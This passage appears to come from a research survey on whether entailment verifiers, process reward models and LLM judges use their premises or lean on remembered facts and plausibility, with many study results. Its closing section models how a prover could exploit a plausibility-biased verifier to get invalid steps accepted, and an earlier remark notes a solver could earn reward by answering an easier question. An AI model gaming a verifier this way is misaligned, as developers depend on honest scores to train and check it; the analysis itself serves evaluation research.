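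McKenna and colleagues replaced the predicate of each premise and kept the names, so they counted every "entail" answer as an error, though they checked the new pairs by hand and found that about a tenth were still entailments. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, with four worked examples in the prompt. They also showed each model the conclusion without the premise and asked whether it was true.

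All three models accepted more of the broken steps when they believed the conclusion. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entail" for a conclusion it held to be true as for other conclusions, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely and PaLM 2.0 times. The table gives GPT-3.5's share of "entail" answers:

| Condition | Conclusions it held true | Other conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Original premises | 77.6% | 63.6% |
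| Predicate replaced | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| Predicate replaced, with an instruction to ignore whether the statements are true | 39.0% | 17.6% |

GPT-3.5 clearly used the premises, since it accepted far fewer conclusions after the change. But it still accepted 41.3% of the conclusions it judged true, and telling it to ignore whether they were true barely helped.

The original pairs alone couldn't have established this. In ordinary data, true conclusions may follow from their premises more often than false ones do, so a model that reasoned perfectly could also accept true ones more often. The new predicate removes the entailment from nearly every pair, which mostly rules out that explanation.

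LLaMA and PaLM had the same bias as GPT-3.5, although their developers had not fine-tuned them to follow instructions. McKenna and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text.

### Replacing the names

McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", real names that are rare in news text, or real names that are common there. None of these changes affects the correct answer. With rare names, one step became "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies. So Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies."

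The table shows recall, the share of valid steps that each model accepted.

| Names in the step | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare real names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common real names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

GPT-3.5 lost 37 points of recall when common names replaced the original ones, although the logic was unchanged. Precision, the share of accepted steps that were valid, moved by 7 points or less for every model. The models apparently accepted many of the original steps partly because the names helped them retrieve the facts.

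All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more a model has read about something, the worse it becomes at new inferences about it. Another possible explanation is that a model rejects valid steps when the conclusion seems implausible given what it has learned. A model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki may reject "Helsinki exports Granny Smith" for this reason, but have no similar reason to reject a claim about Sloterdijk's cookies. This would be much like the way its knowledge leads it to accept an invalid step when the conclusion is familiar. The recall figures are consistent with both explanations.

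A step verifier could therefore score a valid argument too low because its conclusion is surprising, or a bad argument too high because its conclusion is well known.

Placeholders don't remove every shortcut. With the names masked and the predicates replaced, the models were still 1.6 (LLaMA), 1.8 (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 (PaLM) times as likely to accept a step if the premise's phrase was rarer than the conclusion's. Relative frequency doesn't depend on what the phrases mean, but it is a reasonable basis for guessing in ordinary text, where specific words like "sprint" tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, like "run".

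### Steps where memory gives the wrong answer

McKenna and colleagues then split the original pairs by whether the model's memory favored the right label. Memory helps with "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube", because the conclusion is a known fact and also follows from the premise. It gives the wrong answer when the two statements are swapped, because Google did buy YouTube, but owning it doesn't imply having bought it.

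Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this comparison on two later models in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. The score in the table summarises how well a model separates valid from invalid steps over all possible thresholds, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Source | Memory points to the right label | Memory points to the wrong label |
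|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | McKenna and colleagues | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | McKenna and colleagues | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | McKenna and colleagues | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Liu and colleagues | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | Liu and colleagues | 81.1 | 0.0 |

The later models did no better than the earlier ones, but the comparison isn't exact. Liu and colleagues gave their models no worked examples, which McKenna and colleagues had found helpful. The hard group was also large, with 828 of the 1,784 test pairs in the later study.

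McKenna and colleagues also ran a smaller check on GPT-4. Its F1 score was 85.1 on pairs where relying on memory would give the right label and 67.6 where it would give the wrong one. A random classifier could reach 70.3 and 62.0 on the same groups, so GPT-4's advantage over guessing fell from 14.8 points to 5.6. They used a majority vote of the three other models to estimate which conclusions GPT-4 believed, without asking GPT-4, so some pairs may be in the wrong group.

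Remembered facts may not explain all of the drop. When Liu and colleagues replaced the names with general types, their models' scores on the hard group rose only to 0.5 and 2.4. Masking should have made most of the facts unrecognisable, so something else probably made these pairs difficult, perhaps the frequency shortcut or a tendency to accept conclusions general enough to be true of most things. Masking helped more in the earlier study, where it raised LLaMA's score on the hard group from 8.1 to 34.4 and PaLM's from 31.5 to 46.6.

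### Two causes and the tests that find them

Liu and colleagues distinguish the two causes by where the model learns the shortcut. A conclusion-only classifier does well because a labelled dataset contains cues such as "nobody" and "sleeping", while attestation bias comes from pretraining. The same premise swap can catch both, but it can't tell them apart. Other tests can:

| Test | If the model relies on label cues | If the model relies on remembered facts |
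|---|---|---|
| Train a conclusion-only baseline on the dataset | It scores well above the most common label | It may score no better than guessing |
| Ask the model whether the conclusion is true | The answer needn't predict the verdict | The answer predicts the verdict |
| Swap the premise and keep the names | The verdict often survives, because the cue is in the conclusion | The verdict survives mainly for conclusions the model believes |
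| Replace the names in premise and conclusion | The verdict mostly stays the same, because words such as "nobody" remain | The model accepts fewer conclusions |

Tests from 2025 show that label cues still affect entailment models. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every premise in the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI with "Something is happening" and counted how often a model still gave the original label. A good classifier would call nearly every conclusion neutral. RoBERTa matched the original label 23.3 percentage points more often on the Easy part than on the Hard part, where it did worse than random guessing. A model that follows the cues would produce this pattern, because cues in the Hard part point to the wrong label.

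Datasets written by language models aren't cleaner than those written by people. On the three such datasets in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, classifiers that saw only the conclusion got 86% to 96% of the labels right.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that language models already rely on the relative frequency of phrases, and that fine-tuning on entailment data makes them rely on it more. Fine-tuning could similarly make them rely more on remembered facts. McKenna and colleagues speculate that the supervised classifiers in Poliak and colleagues' study may have used such facts too.

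Verifiers for science proofs seem particularly prone to ignoring the premises, because the truth of the conclusion can itself predict the label in their training data. The model learns which conclusions are true during pretraining, and fine-tuning then rewards it for using that knowledge. Asking the verifier's underlying model which conclusions are true, then splitting the steps with swapped premises by its answers, could reveal this problem.

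### Validity against believability in newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare valid and invalid syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions, rather than swapping premises. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so a model that rejects "Whales are fish. All fish have gills. So whales have gills" may do so because of the first premise rather than the conclusion. A premise swap avoids this ambiguity by holding the conclusion constant. Results from the two designs therefore aren't interchangeable, and a small gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions doesn't give a verifier's retention rate.

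In the broadest of these studies, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They started with 40, many adapted from psychology research, and made three more versions of each by reversing the order of the premises, replacing the meaningful words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", or doing both. One invalid item with a true conclusion is "All things with an engine need oil. Cars need oil. So cars have engines."

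Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as a gap in accuracy. They subtracted a model's accuracy on items where validity and believability conflict from its accuracy on items where they agree. The average gap was 10.8 points, but it varied widely:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Valid syllogisms accepted | Validity and belief agree | Validity and belief conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
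| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |

The four most accurate models got nearly all of the conflicting items right. This is more informative than their gaps, which were all below 2 points, because small gaps are almost inevitable at 99% accuracy. The nonsense versions make memorisation an unlikely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B.

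The large gaps are harder to interpret because Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid items with believable conclusions, and 58 valid and 64 invalid items with unbelievable or nonsense conclusions. A model that answered "incorrect" to every item would be right on 64 of the 82 items where validity and belief agree (78%) and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict (26%). It would show a 52-point gap even though believability had no effect on its answers.

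Llama 3.2 3B comes close to this pattern. It accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so most of its 46.9-point gap probably comes from a general tendency to reject. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many syllogisms, which produces a negative gap in the same way. The 10.8-point average therefore overstates how much these models relied on belief. DeepSeek V3.1's 7.9-point gap has a similar problem, since the model rejected 8% of the valid items and accepted almost none of the invalid ones.

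Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid syllogisms. Their 1,280 items cover all 64 possible combinations of premise types, each with ten sets of words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Qwen3-14B, a newer model than the Qwen2.5-32B whose results appear in the first section, did as follows:

| Kind of syllogism | Answering directly | After writing out its reasoning |
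|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 97% | 95% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 91% | 99% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 97% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both show a content effect, but someone using them as verifiers would face different errors. When it answered directly, Qwen3-14B accepted only 9% of the invalid arguments for plausible conclusions but rejected 39% of the valid arguments for implausible ones. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32% of the invalid arguments for plausible conclusions, and still accepted 13% after writing out its reasoning.

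Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models, in their activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each input. They averaged the activations for syllogisms that a model had judged valid and subtracted the average for those it had judged invalid, which gives a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's judgements of single statements as true or false. The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Comparisons with the directions for harmless requests and for whether one category includes another gave values between −0.17 and 0.13.

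Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations or subtracting it could also reverse the model's verdicts about validity, which suggests that the overlap influences the answer. Models with more overlap tended to have larger content effects. But when the models wrote out their reasoning, the content effect was much smaller while the overlap was about as large, so the overlap can't be the only factor. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn to conflate validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises.

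Small models still have the problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest system that combines Qwen 3 4B with a logic prover, and reports that the model had a high content effect and limited ability with syllogisms. The contest also includes languages other than English (*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026), and the UFAL-CUNI team found models of this size inadequate for that part.

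They also criticise the contest's ranking, which rewards accuracy and penalises the content effect. When a system makes only a few errors on a small test, chance can decide whether those errors fall on plausible or implausible conclusions, so the ranking can heavily penalise an accurate system by chance. They warn that the contest's data and metrics may not reliably separate a real content effect from statistical noise.

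## Do step scorers and evidence judges notice missing or swapped context?

Elazar et al. and McKenna et al. tested models that compare one short text with another. Systems that check arguments usually get more context. A proof verifier gets several facts, a process reward model gets a question and all the earlier steps of a solution, and a judge in a fact-checking system gets a set of documents. Researchers have removed or swapped this context for reward models and judges, but they don't appear to have done so for verifiers trained on entailment trees, even though these fit the definition of a step verifier most closely.

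### Verifiers trained on entailment trees

No published study seems to have deleted or swapped the premises given to one of these verifiers and recorded the effect on its scores. The standard evaluation on EntailmentBank wouldn't show whether a verifier ignores its premises, because it grades the finished tree. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the official code aligns a generated tree with the reference tree, then compares the facts at the bottom, the structure of the steps and the wording of the intermediate conclusions. A verifier that ignored the premises might lead the search to worse trees and so lower the evaluation results, but a weak step-writing model would lower them too.

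*Entailer* is probably the easiest system to test because the model that Tafjord and colleagues trained gives both a step score and a direct score, which estimates whether a single statement is true. A tester could delete one necessary premise from each accepted step, then check whether the model still accepts the step more often when the conclusion's direct score is above 0.5 than when it is below.

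The same model can also take the question, a candidate answer and a background passage as optional inputs when it scores a step. The tester would have to leave these out, because the passage might supply the deleted premise, or the question and answer might show that the conclusion is the expected one.

Yang and colleagues' verifier is another candidate. It has no direct score, so the tester would need a different language model to estimate which conclusions sound plausible. The tester could also use Sanyal and colleagues' model, which handles premises of several sentences that may require more than one inference. Deleting one sentence from a long premise is less likely to break the entailment, so each deletion would need to be checked. People are a sensible choice for this, because Sanyal and colleagues found that humans did better than language models at simple deductions, although the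 models did better at combining facts across long texts.

EntailmentBank's steps suit a deletion test. Dalvi and colleagues told annotators to make a single inference in each step, such as combining two facts or applying one rule, so most steps should have few unnecessary premises. The dataset also includes a corpus of other sentences about science and everyday knowledge, where a tester could find replacement premises on the same subject. But nearly all the conclusions are true, so the tester would have to get valid steps with false conclusions from elsewhere, such as BaRDa.

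Until someone runs this test, the closest evidence comes from sentence-pair classifiers. Their response to a premise swap depended so much on the training and test data that it doesn't clearly predict how a verifier trained on proof steps would respond.

### Removing the question from a maths solution

A reward model scores another model's output, and developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its answers. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. For a PRM, the premises are the question and the earlier steps, and the conclusion is the step being scored.

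A PRM doesn't quite measure entailment. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write the ideal score after k steps as

P(y₁…yₖ is correct | x)

where x is the question and y₁ to yₖ are the steps. Suppose a solution wrongly calculates that a shop sold 8 apples on Monday, then doubles this to get 16. The second step follows from the first, so a step verifier should accept it. A PRM should give it a low score because the solution has already gone wrong.

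Xu and colleagues tested four reward models: Skywork's open PRMs with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a PRM and an outcome reward model based on Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. They used five sets of maths questions, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). For the PRMs, they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

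In one experiment, Xu and colleagues had a small Qwen model write 32 solutions to each question, then measured the absolute change in each solution's score from the smaller Skywork model when they altered the input. Removing the question generally changed the score least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed it more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed it most, especially on GSM8K. Removing half of the solution's steps also tended to change the score more than removing the question. Xu and colleagues present these differences as density plots without averages, and an absolute difference doesn't show whether the score rose or fell, so the results give neither a score drop nor a retention rate.

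They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the importance of understanding the problem has been overstated. But the random-number result shows that the model does use the question, because the solution stayed the same and only the question could have altered the score. The model seems to compare the solution with the question when one is given, and to score the solution alone otherwise.

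A model may reasonably score a solution without seeing the question. Take the solution "Ann has 3 red marbles and 4 blue ones. 3 + 4 = 7. So she has 7 marbles." It repeats the information that the tester deleted, so anyone could guess the question. A model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct without knowing the question should, in effect, average over all the questions the solution could be answering, and this solution is correct for nearly all of them. A strict step verifier should still reject the first step, because the deletion leaves no premises to support the claim about Ann's marbles.

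Removing the first half of the steps is closer to an ordinary premise deletion, since the last step stays the same but loses much of what it depends on. The larger effect suggests that this PRM depends on earlier steps, although a solution that starts halfway through is also an unusual input. Removing the last half also removes the step whose score the test records, so it isn't a premise ablation.

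### What the missing question costs

Xu and colleagues also measured how these changes affect which solution the reward model picks. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four collections. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from 8.

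| Reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question removed | First half of steps removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 23.2% |

Removing the question reduced performance by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Xu and colleagues call this minor, but the reward models had added only 2.1 to 10.4 points with the question. Without it, the Skywork models lost 19% and 7% of that gain, and the Llama models lost 29% and 23%. Differences of less than a point may also be noise. When choosing from 8 solutions on one collection, the smaller Skywork model scored 86.4% without the question and 84.6% with it.

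In the last column, the question is the wrong one, so none of the solutions answers it. A perfect scorer would reject them all and choose no better than chance. A scorer that uses the question should therefore fall to the level of "no reward model". Both Llama models fell slightly below that level, and the larger Skywork model lost 2.7 points of its 3.0-point benefit. The smaller Skywork model kept about half of its benefit, so it must have used some signal in the solutions themselves, perhaps arithmetic errors.

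These accuracies depend only on how the solutions are ranked. After a swap, all the scores could fall together or all stay high without changing which solution comes first, so the scores themselves are needed to show whether the scorer still accepts the solutions.

### Swapping the question

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how much scores changed and whether they rose or fell. They tested Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on altered versions of solutions from ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the errors. As a control, they rephrased the solutions or changed their verbosity. Both models' scores moved by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of these cases, so neither model was simply reacting to the presence of an edit.

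They then paired each solution with an unrelated question. Skywork's model most often lowered its score by about 0.8, while Qwen's model mostly kept its high scores.

Skywork's model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score as the overall score. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

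Qwen's result has a possible innocent explanation. "3 + 4 = 7" is a sound step under any question, so a model that checks each step for errors might be right to find none. Suppose the marble solution comes with a question about the speed of a train. These made-up scores show what should happen:

| Step | Right question | Wrong question, scorer that uses it | Wrong question, scorer that checks only arithmetic |
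|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has 3 red marbles and 4 blue ones. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| So the answer is 7. | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| **Last step** | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| **Lowest step** | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Without the question, the arithmetic step should keep its score, but the other two steps should score lower because they depend on the question. The lowest score should fall even if only one step loses its support. Qwen's lowest score mostly stayed high, so the model gave every step in those solutions a high score, including the steps that stated facts from the missing question.

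Another possibility is that Qwen's scores were already too low to fall much, since ProcessBench includes wrong solutions, whose lowest scores may be near 0. This can't explain the whole result, because Tiwari and colleagues describe the retained scores as high. Many of Qwen's scores also fell by about 1 when they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, which is possible only for solutions that started near 1.

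Qwen's model may also have been trained on few solutions paired with the wrong question, since training solutions normally answer the questions they come with. If so, the weakness would rarely matter in ordinary use, where the solver tries to answer the question it receives. It would matter more if developers used the scorer to reward a solver during training, because the solver might earn the same reward by correctly answering an easier question.

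The results were different for solutions with inserted assumptions. Qwen's model penalised some heavily and others hardly at all, and Skywork's model was more lenient overall. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work mainly as detectors of fluent text. That doesn't fit Skywork's response to the swapped questions, since the solution was equally fluent with either question. But a scorer could detect an unrelated question by counting shared words. Replacing only the question's numbers with random ones, as Xu and colleagues did, would be a harder test for both models.

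### Missing steps in medical reasoning

Deleting an earlier step is a PRM test closer to deleting a premise. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 6,500 test questions, each with a correct chain of medical reasoning and a corrupted one. One of their 14 types of error is deleting a step that later steps need. They also trained a PRM on 6,870 other questions of the same kind. It was the most accurate model they tested, but it still missed nearly half of the errors from deleted steps.

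The trained model raised few false alarms on correct chains (2.1% when physicians had reviewed its training data), so it was accepting most steps before the corruption, and the missed errors resemble a retention rate of nearly one half. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts missed errors and doesn't compare each step's score before and after the deletion. Some of the misses may also be disputable, since a clinician might consider the deleted step too obvious to state. On a sample of 1,000 candidate chains, independent physicians agreed on 84.7% of the step labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69).

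### Judges with and without the source

Many developers use a general-purpose language model as a judge and instruct it to check a text against documents. The documents are the premises, and each claim in the text is a conclusion.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same prompt with and without the source document. The judges assessed 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag.

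The three judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document and between 0.565 and 0.587 without it, where 0.5 is chance, so they were clearly using the documents. The best judge without the document scored far below the worst judge with it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

A judge that requires evidence would call every claim unsupported when the document is missing and get a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, so a low score without the document isn't a fault in itself. The share of claims that the judge accepts without evidence is more revealing. Kumar and colleagues report that, without the document, the judge flagged 43% of the supported claims and so accepted 57%. Its balanced accuracy implies that it also accepted about 40% to 44% of the unsupported claims. With the document, it flagged only 15% of the supported claims.

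Judges that lack the evidence can flag correct text as well as miss errors. On RAGTruth, which contains answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages, the judges without the passages flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers. They also missed errors that only the passages could reveal. For example, one answer stated that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from the passages. A judge without the passages found nothing wrong with this in three separate runs. When it was given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

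Kumar and colleagues also swapped the source, giving the judge passages of the same length that belonged to another answer:

| Source given to the judge | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Passages for another answer | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right passages | 92.3% | 7.5 |

Kumar and colleagues treat the extra false alarms as harm, which they would be in a working system. In a premise-ablation test, the alarms are closer to the right response, because the swapped passages didn't support the answer, even though it contained no errors relative to its own source. The count is high partly because they ran the judge three times and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run.

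The errors-found column is less reliable than the LLM-AggreFact result, which uses human labels directly. For the errors-found column, a small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched an error that people had marked. On a larger sample from the same collection, a stricter rule based on quoted text gave 95% without the source and 92% with it, which removes the advantage of having the source.

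Having the source also helped much less in some settings, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for claims in dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use such long documents.

### Verdicts without the evidence

The Kumar study removed the source or replaced it with one from another item. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a subtler swap in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave judges a packet of passages for each of 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The normal packet contained the evidence that annotators had collected for the claim, plus filler. The altered packet contained only passages written for other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim being judged. The judge could call the claim supported, refuted or conflicting,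 or answer that it didn't have enough information, which was the expected response to the altered packet.

| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided with the evidence | 203 | 146 |
| Claims decided without it | 43 | 21 |
| Same verdict with and without it | 33 | 17 |
| Verdicts without it that match the dataset's label | 27 | 17 |

The smaller judge still decided 14% of the 300 claims without the evidence, and the larger one 7%. The larger judge's rate is lower partly because it was more reluctant to decide anything. The smaller judge kept 33 of the 203 verdicts (16%) it had given with the evidence, and the larger kept 17 of 146 (12%). Each of these rates has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference between the judges is not clear. The rates combine supported, refuted and conflicting verdicts, but a step verifier would wrongly accept a claim only when the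 judge called it supported, which happened 11 times with the smaller judge and 7 times with the larger.

Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat the 43 and 21 verdicts as a clean error rate, because some of the replacement passages may have been relevant to the claim and the models may have answered from memory. The verdicts matched the dataset's labels in 63% and 81% of cases, which fits both explanations. Remembering the right answer is harmless if the user only wants to know whether a claim is true, but in a step verifier it is attestation bias. Someone would have to compare the 64 verdicts with their passages to find out how many came from memory.

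For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the replacement passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both single judges correctly declined to decide. A more elaborate system, in which copies of the smaller model proposed evidence and another copy checked it, took this unrelated passage as proof that the claim was false.

The order of the passages also affected the verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues asked the smaller judge for a verdict on each of 300 claims five times, with the full evidence in a different order each time. It gave the same verdict all five times on only 200 claims. Its verdicts depend on the evidence, but partly on the order of the passages, which shouldn't matter.

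Poor evidence can mislead a judge that uses it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checkers on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. Two classifiers trained on the claims alone got about 62% right, more than the language models that received retrieved evidence. Adding the evidence lowered the language models' accuracy. The keyword search used for retrieval found only about 18% of the relevant documents even in its top 20 results, so the models often had little that could support a verdict. A model that relied on those documents would have good reason to abandon a correct verdict, and the test would mark it wrong, because it graded models on whether the claim was true and not on whether the documents supported it. The drop in accuracy may therefore show that the models were using the evidence.

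### Trusting an incomplete record

A judge can also depend too much on one part of its context. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Each item asked which RFC specified something on a given date and gave an answer that cited one RFC. In 48 items the answer was wrong because a newer RFC had already replaced the cited one. The other items had correct answers, 48 of which cited an RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

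Shah and colleagues gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, after removing explicit statements that one had replaced the other. Sometimes they also gave it a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught under each way of presenting the gap.

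| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The drop recurred when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves shared 12 items.

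For a step verifier, the "in force" result is weaker evidence of a fault than the "no replacement recorded" result. If a premise states that a document is in force, the conclusion that it is current does follow. That premise is false, but the titles and abstracts only hint at the replacement. The "no replacement recorded" line is true, but it doesn't establish that the document is current, because a document can be out of date without anyone having recorded it. With that line added, the judges still caught far fewer faults than they did from the texts alone.

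Presenting the line as an unverified note or adding the warning restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of the 48 updated documents as replaced when it had only the texts, none with the incomplete record, and 8 again with the warning. Shah and colleagues think the judges went back to judging from the texts rather than learning to weigh them against the record. The reply format may explain some of Gemini's failures to report faults. When the researchers gave judges a code for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, and the other judges used it on three at most.

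Kumar and colleagues found something similar with news summaries. A judge given the original article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered this to 0.618, not far above the 0.565 it scored with neither. With both, the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone, probably because it objected to true statements that the added summary left out.

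All of these judges could do well on a simple test of whether they respond to the premises. If a tester deleted the "in force" line, many of their verdicts would change. To find out whether a judge uses all of its context, the tester has to remove each part separately and compare the effects.

### How closely the evidence fits step verifiers

| Type of model | Its premises | Main findings | Relevance to step verifiers |
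|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers trained on entailment trees | Facts and earlier conclusions | No published ablation found | By analogy only, from sentence-pair classifiers |
| Process reward models | The question and earlier steps | Removing the question had little effect. After a swap, Skywork's 7B model usually fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's mostly kept its scores. A medical model missed nearly half of the errors from deleted steps. | Direct for maths and medical solutions. By analogy for entailment, because a PRM also penalises valid steps that follow from earlier mistakes. |
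| Prompted judges with documents | Source texts, evidence packets and records | Sources raised balanced accuracy from at most 0.587 to at least 0.775. Two judges kept 12% to 16% of their verdicts without the evidence. Four judges trusted an incomplete record over the texts. | Direct for claims about documents. By analogy for steps with two or three short premises. |

The analogy between judges and step verifiers is weakest on input length. A judge can miss the relevant passage in a long document, while a verifier with two short premises doesn't have to search. But the verifier may more easily supply a missing premise, such as "Metals conduct electricity", from general knowledge.

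Kumar and colleagues' design could help test for the fault that matters in step verifiers, which is accepting unsupported claims because they seem plausible. Their judges gave a verdict on each claim without its document, which measures how plausible the judge rates the claim. Splitting the unsupported claims by that verdict would show whether a judge that has the document is more likely to accept the claims it rated plausible without it.

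## Can a prover exploit a verifier that ignores the premises?

A prover writes the steps that a verifier checks. If the verifier partly ignores the premises, the prover can raise its scores by writing plausible conclusions, whether or not they follow from the premises. The gain depends on how much the verifier relies on plausibility and how hard the prover searches for high scores.

### When an invalid step outscores a valid one

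A simple model treats the step score as a mixture of validity and conclusion plausibility:

step score = w × V + (1 − w) × p

V is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, p is the plausibility of the conclusion from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the verifier gives to validity. The verifier's score depends only on validity when w = 1 and only on plausibility when w = 0.

Suppose a valid step has an unfamiliar conclusion with a plausibility of 0.5, and an invalid step has a familiar one with a plausibility of 0.95. The valid step scores w + 0.5(1 − w) and the invalid one scores 0.95(1 − w). The invalid step scores higher when 0.45(1 − w) > w, or when w is below 0.45/1.45, about 0.31.

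| Weight on validity (w) | Valid step, p = 0.5 | Invalid step, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

More generally, if the invalid conclusion is more plausible by a gap g, the invalid step scores higher than the valid one when w < g/(1 + g). Since g can't exceed 1, this can't happen when w is at least 0.5.

A prover may have no valid step to offer, because the claim is false or the proof is too hard to find. An invalid step then only has to reach the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the invalid step in the table passes when w is below about 0.47. When w is between 0.31 and 0.47, the verifier scores the valid step higher but would accept either.

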